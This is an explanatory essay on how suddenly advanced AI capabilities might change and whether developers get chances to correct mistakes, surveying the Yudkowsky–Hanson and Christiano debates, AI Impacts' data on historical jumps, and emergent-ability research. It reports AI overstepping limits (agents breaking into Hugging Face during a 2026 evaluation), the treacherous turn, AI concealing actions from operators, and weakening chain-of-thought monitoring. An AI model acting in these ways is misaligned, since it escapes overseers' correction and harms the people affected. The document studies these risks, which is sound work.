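# Sudden and unpredictable capability change in advanced AI, and the limited chances to correct mistakes

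## The argument in outline

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how much warning people will get before a serious failure, and how many chances they will have to correct mistakes. Some expect AI systems to gain powerful abilities abruptly, to then behave in ways that people could not have predicted from earlier systems, and to do irreversible harm if the first attempt to make them safe fails. Others expect gradual progress, with many smaller failures from which developers can learn. The best-known pessimist is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued against him about the speed of the change in a long public debate in 2008, and neither persuaded the other.

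### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. To make one, engineers arrange billions of numbers, called weights, in a repetitive mathematical structure. An optimisation algorithm then uses trillions of words of text to adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next word. This stage, called pre-training, takes months and very large amounts of computing power. Afterwards the developer trains the model with examples of good answers and scores for its own attempts, until it follows instructions and declines certain requests. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, call such systems "grown, not crafted". In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of their book, the journalist Jakub Kraus (2025) explains the phrase by pointing out that engineers can read ordinary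 software line by line, but nobody can look at 500 billion numbers and tell what behaviour they will produce.

No one writes down a list of abilities at any point in this process. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had learned to continue text. Burden (2023) recounts in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* that, with a suitable prompt, it could also add numbers, summarise documents, answer questions and write poems. Developers therefore find out what a model can do by testing it once it exists.

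Such tests can miss abilities that a system has. *Capability* means what an AI system can do when someone uses or prompts it well, so a tester with a clumsy prompt will underestimate it. A low score may only mean that nobody has yet found the right way to prompt the system, although a high score is good evidence that the ability is there.

*Alignment* is a different property from capability. An aligned AI system pursues what its developers or users intend, even when nobody checks. The definition includes unchecked behaviour because a capable system might behave well under observation for reasons that have little to do with its developers' aims. Burden defines alignment more loosely, as behaving according to the values of some person, institution or humanity as a whole. A highly capable model may be badly aligned, and a well-aligned model may not be capable enough to be useful.

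### Three claims that people run together

One claim is that **capability may change abruptly**. This could happen in two ways, which call for different responses. A *discontinuity* is a single step worth many years of progress at the previous rate, such as a fifteen-point gain from one system to the next on a test where scores had risen by one point a year. A *trend break* is a lasting change in the rate of progress without a single large step, such as scores on that test starting to rise by three points a year instead.

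The computing power used to train leading AI systems has gone through trend breaks. In figures that Burden reproduces, it doubled about every two years between 1960 and 2010, then every 5.7 months until around 2015, and then about every 9.9 months. Computing power contributes to capability but doesn't directly measure it. Forecasters who miss a trend break can correct their projections after a few new data points, but they can't do this with a discontinuity, because the jump has already happened by the time they first measure it.

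A separate claim is that **behaviour may be hard to extrapolate**. The usual reason is *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in which a system was trained or tested and those it meets in use. For example, a model trained on short conversations might be used to run a company's purchasing for a month. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a more extreme case in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While its abilities are modest, it can do that only by being useful, by answering questions and earning money, and the sponsor grows more pleased as it becomes more capable. Then it becomes capable enough to see that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would serve the goal better. Its goal never changed,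 but all its earlier behaviour suggested that it would keep pleasing the sponsor by being useful. Some researchers conjecture a general version of this, a "sharp left turn", in which capabilities carry over to new domains but alignment does not.

Finally, **a developer may have few attempts before harm is irreversible**. Developers can safely test a model many times and still face one situation in which an error would leave nobody able to correct it. Yudkowsky calls this the "first critical try". According to *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, Reason's review of Bostrom's book, Bostrom similarly thinks that people get one chance to set an AI's final goals correctly, because an AI in operation will resist any change to them. The claim also assumes that some AI system, or several together, would have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that they could disempower humanity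 if they tried.

Any of these claims can be true without the others:

- A change can be fast and predictable. A quantity that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold in five years, and anyone who plots it on a logarithmic scale can read the next value off a straight line.
- It can be slow and surprising. Natural selection spent millions of years favouring human ancestors who survived and reproduced, and an observer would hardly have guessed that their descendants would crave ice cream and Doritos. Yudkowsky and Soares use this mismatch, Kraus reports, to argue that training an AI to be helpful may leave it with goals that nobody chose.
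- It can be gradual and still leave only one attempt. Suppose a government hands its power grid, its payments and its weapons to AI systems over twenty years, one office at a time. No single month stands out. At some point, though, officials can no longer take control back, and a flaw in the systems' goals that comes to light after that will stay.

The pessimistic conclusion does not need all three premises. If capability jumps but behaviour extrapolates well, the methods that kept the last model safe should mostly work on the new one. If behaviour surprises everyone but people can correct every failure, they can repair the damage. If developers get only one attempt but can predict behaviour well, the job is hard, but they can prepare for it. The dangerous combination is poor extrapolation and a failure that nobody can undo. Abrupt change makes this combination worse by removing the intermediate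 systems that developers might have learned from. Evidence that AI progress is smooth therefore weakens the pessimists' case considerably but does not refute it.

### Why trial and repair might stop working

Most engineering depends on finding failures and fixing them. An aircraft maker flies a prototype, finds out what breaks and why, and changes the design. Bostrom imagines the same process in AI. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic, a military drone fires on civilians, and investigators trace both accidents to errors of judgment by the machines. Companies respond with more capable systems, which have fewer accidents. The public concludes that smarter AI is safer, which is true of the systems it has seen so far. Researchers then apply this rule to a far more capable system. It performs as well as they could wish in a closed test environment, so they release it, with disastrous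 results. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn", in which a system cooperates while it is weak and stops when it is strong enough to get its way.

Trial and repair works when people notice a failure, still have the means to make repairs, can apply what they learn to the next version, and have time to do so before that version arrives. If engineers notice failures late or fix them slowly, they still succeed, but with greater losses. The process cannot work at all unless people survive the failure and are able to try again.

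Even then, lessons from survivable failures might be enough if they carry over to the case where failure is final. Yudkowsky's pessimism rests largely on doubt that they will. In *AGI Ruin* (June 2022; AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities), he grants that researchers can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems. But he argues that they have to do their alignment training at a level of capability where mistakes are harmless and then rely on the result at a level where mistakes kill, which is a large distribution shift. Some problems may not show up at the safe level, and others may return after a first patch seemed to remove them.

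He thinks ordinary science would solve the problem given a hundred years and unlimited retries, and that people with a textbook from a century ahead could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His standard of success is also low. He would accept a powerful and useful AGI that had a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. His claim is about what people can do with present methods, in limited time, and with only one try that matters.

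Kraus doubts that the break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first ones strong enough to end human control is as sharp as this argument requires. He writes that Yudkowsky and Soares do not make clear why they expect it to be. Without a sharp break, developers could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safer. Companies rely on a similar hope when they practice iterative deployment, releasing successive systems and learning from the failures of each. Kraus also objects to the comparison with natural selection, because evolution had no engineer who could pause it, run tests and change course.

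Kraus's objection is a good one, but it applies to only part of the argument. If progress is gradual, the last system that people can safely get wrong will closely resemble the first that they cannot, so lessons from the earlier system should carry over better to the later one. People would still have no second attempt if they got the later system wrong, and they may be less likely to notice a gradual transition than a sudden one.

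### A short history of the argument

Alan Turing raised this worry in 1951, when he wrote that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in his 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He reasoned that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine better than any human at such work could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

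Good opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. His most famous line is that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", and Gizmodo, for one, ended the quotation there. In the full passage, which Burden gives, Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Much of the later literature is about whether anyone can meet that condition.

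In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson argued over Good's intelligence explosion in a series of blog posts, which MIRI later published as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson's summary of Yudkowsky's view contains all three claims: a single AI might grow within weeks from weak and unnoticed to strong enough to take over the world; "its values as seen when weak say little about its values when strong"; and others would have no chance in between to see the danger and still stop it.

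Hanson found the rapid growth implausible. He argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, so no single project is likely to get far ahead of the rest. His favourite example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. The team showed the public its first computer mouse, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Twenty deep insights that each doubled a system's power would multiply that power by about a million, but Hanson did not think even that would let one AI take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that economic models describe human beings, and that economists had tested them on nothing else.

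Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought these ideas to a wide public in 2014. He classified takeoffs, meaning transitions from human-level to far superhuman AI, by how long they last. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the book, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one as little as minutes. When the Oxford Martin School (2014) announced the book, it stressed the one advantage humans have in Bostrom's account, that they get to make the first move.

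In *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), Yudkowsky put less emphasis on speed and argued that most of the danger comes from having to get the important things right on the first critical try. He and Soares restated the case for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), whose title nearly states its full thesis, and called for an international halt to work that could lead to superintelligence. Kraus judges that they leave open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what people will do before one exists.

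### What would settle the dispute

Part of the disagreement is about questions that people can check. Have earlier technologies made sudden jumps, and does AI resemble the ones that did? Do new abilities appear without warning as models grow, or do the tests make smooth improvement look sudden? How well have forecasts based on past trends matched later models? The past may also be a poor guide if AI systems take over much of AI research, so another question is how much that alone could speed up AI progress.

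The remaining questions are about safety. Can developers predict from good behaviour in tests how a more capable model will act with more freedom? Which failures would be impossible to correct, and at what point? What have developers learned from past failures? If people see a danger in advance, how long will they have to act, and what could give them more time?

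## Whether advanced AI resembles earlier technologies

Forecasts of how suddenly AI will advance often rely on comparisons with earlier technologies. People who expect gradual progress point out that most machines improved in small steps, while people who expect a jump cite the atomic bomb. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, collected historical data to find out how common jumps have been, and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results.

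### How often technologies have jumped

The researchers chose a measure, such as the height of the tallest building, and listed its record values over time. For each new record, they extended a straight line or an exponential curve from the earlier records and calculated how many more years that trend would have taken to reach the same value. Grace called a jump robust if she judged it to be clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend.

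The group examined 37 trends and found ten events that robustly delivered more than a century of progress at once. Five more, including the Eiffel Tower, delivered between ten and a hundred years of progress. Another 48 events were at least ten years ahead of the best-guess curve, but the earlier data were too noisy or sparse for this to mean much.

| Event | Measure | What changed |
|---|---|---|
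| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | 13 metres to 62.5 metres |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About five times the weight of any earlier ship |
| Transatlantic telegraph cables, 1858 and 1866 (two events) | Time to send a short message | More than a week to less than a day |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | About 1 mile to 25 miles |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | About four times the fastest liner |
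| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span | Far outside the earlier run of records |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 2 to 4,500 times that of TNT |
| Intercontinental missile, 1958 | Time for a weapon to travel from Moscow to New York | About 14 hours to 24 minutes |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | About 30 to over 90 kelvin |

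Several famous inventions are missing from the table. The group found no jump in the trends for American syphilis cases and deaths when penicillin arrived, partly because an earlier drug already worked and deaths were already falling. The printing press seems to have started a period of faster growth in book production without a clear single jump. Only two of the trends concerned AI, and neither showed a jump. Computer chess improved steadily, though one result in 2008 stands out for being four years ahead of the trend. AlexNet, the 2012 program that made neural networks the standard way to label images, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

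How large a jump in technology appears can depend on which curve is fitted to the earlier trend. The ship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, on a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Anyone measuring a jump in AI also has to choose a curve, and has a much shorter history to fit it to.

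### Nuclear weapons by weight and by price

Nuclear weapons are the standard example of a technological jump. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares explosives by how many kilograms of TNT would have the same explosive effect as one kilogram of each. Between about the year 800 and 1942, the figure for the best explosive rose from roughly 0.5 to roughly 2, which is two doublings in 1,100 years. The figure for Fat Man, the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki, was around 4,500. That increase equals another eleven doublings, which would have taken some 6,000 years at the old pace, based on these round numbers. AI Impacts' own fit gives about 7,000 years, and its alternative fits still give more than 3,000.

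The first atomic bombs gave no clear gain in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, and enough ammonium nitrate for the same explosion cost $5,600. Building another Fat Man-type bomb in 1946 cost around $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 including a share of the Manhattan Project's costs. The evidence is thin, because the conventional prices cover only the explosive material and the price of the bomb comes from an anecdote.

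The price of nuclear bombing fell later. The forum essay *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that by 1950, when the American stockpile had passed a hundred weapons, nuclear bombing cost about a tenth as much as firebombing for the same number of deaths, even counting the Manhattan Project. So power per kilogram jumped in a single step, while the change in power per dollar was something more like a trend break.

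AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that one measure jumped and the other did not because people search hardest for improvements in what they care about most, and usually find plenty of small ones. Armies care about cost, and somewhat less about weight. People in a city under attack might care more about weight, since it determines how much destruction one aircraft can carry. Steady progress on the measure a technology's buyers care about most can therefore hide a sudden change for everyone else.

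The atomic bomb is also a looser analogy for AI than its popularity implies. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) points out that when Yudkowsky and others compare AI with nuclear technology, they are usually referring to how a single pile of uranium goes quickly from inert to highly reactive. The jump in explosive power that came with nuclear weapons was a different event, which AI Impacts attributes mainly to the enormous gap between chemical and nuclear energy. That jump is therefore weak evidence about whether one AI system could cross a threshold and rapidly become much more capable.

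### What the jumps had in common

Several of these jumps came from a threshold in another quantity. Aeroplanes got faster every year after 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic until its range reached about 1,600 miles. The first to cross, in 1919, raised the transatlantic speed record by years of progress at once. Missiles followed the same pattern, and Grace thinks that anyone who had watched rockets improve could have forecast that jump. An AI system could similarly improve for years while still failing at a long task that requires every step to be right, and then begin to succeed.

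Nuclear weapons and the 1987 superconductor drew on physics that scientists had only just discovered or had thought impossible. The *Great Eastern*, which never filled its cargo holds, seems to have been built mainly because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel liked the idea. The Paris Gun may have been feasible for some time before the German army wanted a weapon that traded accuracy and payload for range.

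Jumps were far more common in product features, such as the size of a ship, than in other measures. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the less certain ones, compared with 0.7 for the other measures. Jumps also tended to come with lasting acceleration. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them at least one of these changes coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect further fast progress rather than a one-off.

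The study's figures are only a rough guide to the odds of a sudden jump in AI. About a third of the trends (32%) had at least one robust jump of a century or more. But the group had looked for trends that people thought might be discontinuous, and had offered bounties for suggestions, so Grace treats the figure as at best an upper bound for an arbitrary trend. The average trend had about one such jump per thousand years, yet these jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress in the sample. The sample includes too few AI trends to show whether AI differs from the other technologies.

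### Christiano's case for continuity

In *Takeoff speeds*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) gives a reason to expect continuity that does not depend on counting cases. He argues that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will normally make it first. A slightly worse version of an incredibly capable AI would still be very valuable, speeding up economic growth and strengthening armies almost as much as the better version would. Weaker systems should therefore have transformed the world before the incredibly capable AI arrives.

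To make the disagreement testable, Christiano's *Arguments about fast takeoff* defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% annual growth, output takes more than two decades to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19% annual growth, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Even this slow takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history, but governments and companies would live through several years of obvious upheaval before the most extreme phase.

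The argument applies only to things that people are trying to improve. Christiano makes this point when he discusses why humans differ so much from chimpanzees. Evolution did not select apes for usefulness, whereas AI developers are trying to make AI useful, so its usefulness should grow steadily. He says other features of a technology change rapidly all the time, which fits AI Impacts' finding about product features. This matters for safety because companies work hard to make AI better at programming but don't set out to make it better at noticing that someone is testing it. Gradual improvement in the first ability is weak evidence that the second will improve gradually.

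In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky answers the essay passage by passage. He grants that every invention has precursors, but argues that a precursor with 95% of the technology may have less than 10% of the effect. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, added little to known techniques but still broke the trend in computer Go. No earlier paper with all but one of Bitcoin's ideas led to a currency with even a tenth of Bitcoin's transactions.

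He also argues that small gains in ability can change what a system has reason to do. An AI that can hide 95% of its actions from its operators will expect to be caught if it misbehaves, so it behaves well, but one that can hide all of them no longer has that reason to wait. The two might score similarly on any test of ability, and the operators would see only good behaviour from the less capable one.

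Yudkowsky expects the economy to stay on trend until the world ends abruptly, because regulators and habit will keep weaker AIs from having much effect. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if lengthy trials and approvals must still follow. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes a similar but milder claim, that AI could improve steadily for years while it remains a small part of the economy, and total output would rise sharply only when AI was about to overtake everything else.

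Yudkowsky's examples show that Christiano's inference can fail, but not how often, because he picked them to illustrate failure. Most progress in AI Impacts' sample came in smaller steps, even though the sample was tilted towards jumps, so continuity is a sensible default for a quantity that many people are competing to raise. Concealment is a harder case for Christiano because nobody competes to raise it and its consequences change at a threshold, as the consequences of flight did when aeroplanes became able to cross the Atlantic.

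The answer affects what people should do now. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* concludes that people who expect a slower takeoff should focus less on getting every technical detail right in advance and more on building the capacity to steer governments and companies as the technology arrives.

### Properties that might set AI apart

Christiano and the historians of technological jumps treat AI as another technology that people build. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), supports the case against this view in *An Alien Mind*, where he writes that AI is "grown more than designed", nearly the same phrase that Yudkowsky and Soares use.

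**Developers train AI rather than design it part by part.** Pachocki writes that researchers can find small mechanisms inside a trained model, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but cannot fully describe how the whole model works. He calls OpenAI's large training runs experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company, and says the results get harder to interpret as the systems become more capable. Experiments have surprised researchers in other fields too. The first ceramic superconductors surprised physicists, whose theory seemed to rule out superconduction much above 30 kelvin. But a physicist can measure the temperature at which a ceramic superconducts, while nobody has a complete list of what to measure in a general-purpose AI.

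**Anyone with a model's weights can copy it immediately.** By the end of 1946, the United States had built nine atomic bombs. A trained model, by contrast, is a file, and its owner can run as many copies as the available computers allow. Any flaw in the model is present in every copy, but a developer that still controls the copies can repair them all.

**Unlike a bridge, advanced AI can act on goals, including by searching for other ways to reach them.** Developers now build agents, AI systems that take a series of actions to carry out tasks. Pachocki expects some agents to pursue objectives of their own and to bargain with, trick or blackmail people along the way. He distinguishes goal alignment, which means trying to accomplish the task people set, from value alignment, which means acting reasonably on general principles when instructions conflict or the situation is new. He considers value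 alignment more important in the long run.

**Unlike a turbine, advanced AI can respond to being tested.** Pachocki wants future AIs to keep human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them. OpenAI's main check has been to read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Its developers try not to reward or punish the contents, so that training gives the model no direct reason to hide anything there. Pachocki reports that this check is becoming less reliable. Models increasingly mix private reasoning with messages and tool use that developers do have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing their reasoning down.

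**Advanced AI can help build its successor.** Pachocki expects AI systems to increasingly drive their own development. People still play a large part. Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents between four and eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

Pachocki bases his forecast of self-improving AI on internal results that he does not show, and a company that sells AI gains from describing it as powerful. His admissions about safety are more persuasive because they run against that interest. He writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. He also writes that machine intelligence has followed computing power fairly dependably over several years, but that he cannot predict how a given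 system will apply its training to unfamiliar situations.

### AI as a normal technology

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, as a tool that people can and should keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They think that people who argue over the speed of AI research mostly focus on the wrong stage of the technology's development.

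They divide the process into stages. Researchers invent new methods, companies turn the methods into products, people adopt the products, and use spreads through society, often only after firms and laws have changed. Each stage has its own maximum speed. On this view, methods can advance suddenly, but an advance has to pass through the slower stages before it changes much.

Electricity is their main historical case. Factory owners saw little gain in productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when they rebuilt factories around production lines and learned to hire, train and organise workers differently. Generative AI may be following a similar path. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used it, but so lightly that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures date from early in the products' life,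 so they are better evidence of how adoption starts than of where it stands now.

Where mistakes are dangerous, adoption is slower still. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 applications that predict people's behaviour or outcomes, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most used statistical methods that were decades old. They also describe a sepsis warning tool for hospitals, made by the company Epic, that looked accurate in the developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

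The same limits slow learning from experience. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess and other games in only hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of driving and collecting data, but this took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough for public roads. Exam results can make AI seem closer to doing real-world work than it is. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, reportedly scored among the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam tests recall of law far more than the work that lawyers do.

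Narayanan and Kapoor also separate an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. People and organisations decide which accounts, money and machines the system may use, so greater capability does not necessarily bring greater power. In the future they describe, a growing share of human work consists of controlling AI.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, rejects most of this, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control can make up for a lack of alignment. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies.

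As of 2026, the economic data favoured Narayanan and Kapoor. The journalist Derek Thompson agreed with them about jobs and growth, since American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. But in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) questioned whether AI was a normal technology and worried about dangerous abilities that even developers do not foresee. Ordinary growth does not settle the matter, because Yudkowsky also predicts it.

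Kapoor and Narayanan replied in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026). They concede that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their case about deliberate misuse therefore rests on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on how well society can absorb an attack, rather than on slow diffusion.

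They favor resilience, the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, over keeping dangerous AI out of people's hands. Nuclear non-proliferation works to some degree because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and they estimate that rivals can match the leading systems within months. Any attempt to stop dangerous AI from spreading would need ever wider controls, and one breakthrough that made training cheaper could still defeat them.

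Kapoor and Narayanan base their alternative on computer security. When self-spreading programs called worms caused billions of dollars in damage, people responded with better software, faster repairs and payments to anyone who reported a flaw. Defenders also adopted tools that found vulnerabilities far faster than people could. For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which helps whether or not an attacker uses AI. They admit that attackers had the advantage for a while in the early internet, that hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended, and that the American government has been slow to invest.

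Building resilience is good advice for harms that a society can survive, but it does not answer the claim about a first critical try, because recovery depends on people still being in charge afterwards. The normal-technology view also assumes that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, and much less while companies develop it. An incident in July 2026 counts against that assumption because it did not depend on customers adopting the agents involved. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Pachocki, the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions outside their task.

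### Which differences affect learning from mistakes

A jump in capability does not by itself stop engineers from trying again. The first transatlantic cable failed after about a month, and its backers laid a working one eight years later. The *Great Eastern* sailed for years after a boiler explosion on its maiden voyage. The George Washington Bridge stood even though its design relied on an unconfirmed theory that long spans needed less stiffening. Although these were some of the most abrupt advances on record, people could still inspect what they had built and repair or replace it.

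The fact that nobody designs an AI model part by part matters little for correcting mistakes. Doctors have used many drugs without knowing how they worked, and learned from the results. Not knowing the mechanism makes a failure harder to diagnose, but the failure is still visible. Copying a model spreads both mistakes and repairs faster. It becomes a serious obstacle to correction once a developer has published the weights, because the developer can no longer recall them.

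Slow diffusion helps because hospitals and banks that take years to adopt a system will run into many of its faults while the stakes are low. But it protects only against harms that depend on adoption. It does little against an attacker with a new tool, or an agent that causes damage during a developer's own tests.

An AI system's goals and its responses to testing are the features that most directly affect whether engineers can find and fix faults through trial and repair. Engineers cannot fix a fault that a system hides from them, and they may lose the ability to fix one if the system resists being changed. Neither problem requires a sudden jump in capability, and neither has a close precedent in the historical record of bridges, ships and explosives. AI that helps build its successor could also leave people less time to find a fault before the next system inherits it.

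## Whether model abilities appear suddenly as models grow

Several of the technological jumps AI Impacts documented happened because another quantity had improved steadily until it crossed a threshold. For example, the range of aeroplanes grew steadily until one could cross the Atlantic. Language models also have a quantity that improves steadily. Researchers can often predict its value for a larger model from smaller ones, but they disagree about whether it lets them predict what the larger model will be able to do.

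### Scaling laws

That quantity is *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

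A scaling law is a formula that predicts loss from the size of a model and the amount of text in its training. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used version, which in simpler letters is:

Loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters (another name for weights) and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers find the other values by fitting the formula to models they have already trained. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became, and the other two terms shrink as N and D grow. If the exponent *a* were 0.3, for example, ten times as many parameters would halve the second term. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to N times D, so a developer can estimate the loss a larger training run would reach before starting it.

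These formulas are easy to get wrong. A 2020 paper concluded that developers should increase parameters much faster than data, so companies trained several early models on too little text. A 2022 paper found that the two should grow at the same rate. Lourie and colleagues blame much of the unreliability of small experiments on poor choices of training settings, such as how far each update moves the weights. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on one with 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law, but with 256 they got an accurate one. They still warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate from small models to large ones.

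### Abilities that smaller models lacked

Even with a perfect forecast of a model's loss, we would not know which tasks the model could do. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They infer that nobody could have predicted such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Scores stay near random guessing until the models reach a certain size, and then rise well above chance.

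One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion parameters and about five times as much computing power to score above that level. The size at which an ability appears therefore depends on both the ability and how developers build and train the model.

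Another test, Word in Context, measures whether a model understands what words mean in particular sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance in the standard set-up. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the design changes they had proposed, so even GPT-3's developers had misjudged what it would take to do better on the test.

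Some training techniques showed a similar pattern. Training models to follow instructions made them worse at unfamiliar tasks if they had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and only helped at around 100 billion. Soon afterwards, though, other researchers got the technique to work in smaller models of a different design. All these results date from 2022 or earlier and concern models far weaker than today's, but *emergent ability* is still the usual name for the pattern. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, still describes these abilities as appearing abruptly rather than gradually.

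### The objection that the scoring creates the jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many apparent jumps come from how researchers score answers. A common rule gives full marks if every token of an answer is right and none otherwise. If a model gets each token right independently with probability *p*, it gets an entire answer of *L* tokens right with probability *p*ᴸ.

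The same arithmetic applies to any task that requires every step to be right. For a task with 20 steps, it gives these results:

| Accuracy on each step | Average number of wrong steps | Chance of completing the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

A researcher who counted wrong steps would see a model improve steadily, while one who recorded only completed tasks would see almost no change until accuracy on each step reached 80%, and then a steep climb. A small test makes the climb look even more sudden, because a model that completes 1% of tasks has about a one in three chance of failing every task in a test of 100, and a researcher could easily conclude that it lacks the ability.

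Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. When they instead counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, scores for the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance under the original rule.

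They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that had supplied many of the examples. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench appeared under one of two scoring rules. One required an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gave a point only if the model rated the correct option highest. When the researchers switched LaMDA from the latter rule to one that gives credit for partial confidence, its jumps disappeared. They also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that bigger models do perform better, but he saw no evidence of anything beyond the combined effect of their parts.

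### Why the whole task still matters

More lenient scoring doesn't change what people can do with a model. Suppose a break-in to a computer network takes 20 steps and any failure raises the alarm. By the arithmetic above, an AI system that gets 80% of steps right would almost never succeed, while one that gets 95% right would succeed about a third of the time. The danger to the network's owner would rise quickly even though the attacker's skill at each step grew gradually.

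Safety teams therefore need to measure both accuracy on each step, which gives earlier warning, and completion of the whole task, which gives a better idea of the possible damage. Predicting completion from accuracy on each step requires a precise estimate, though. If the next model's accuracy on each step could be anywhere from 94% to 96%, its chance of finishing the 20 steps could be anywhere from 29% to 44%, and for longer tasks the range soon becomes too wide to be much use.

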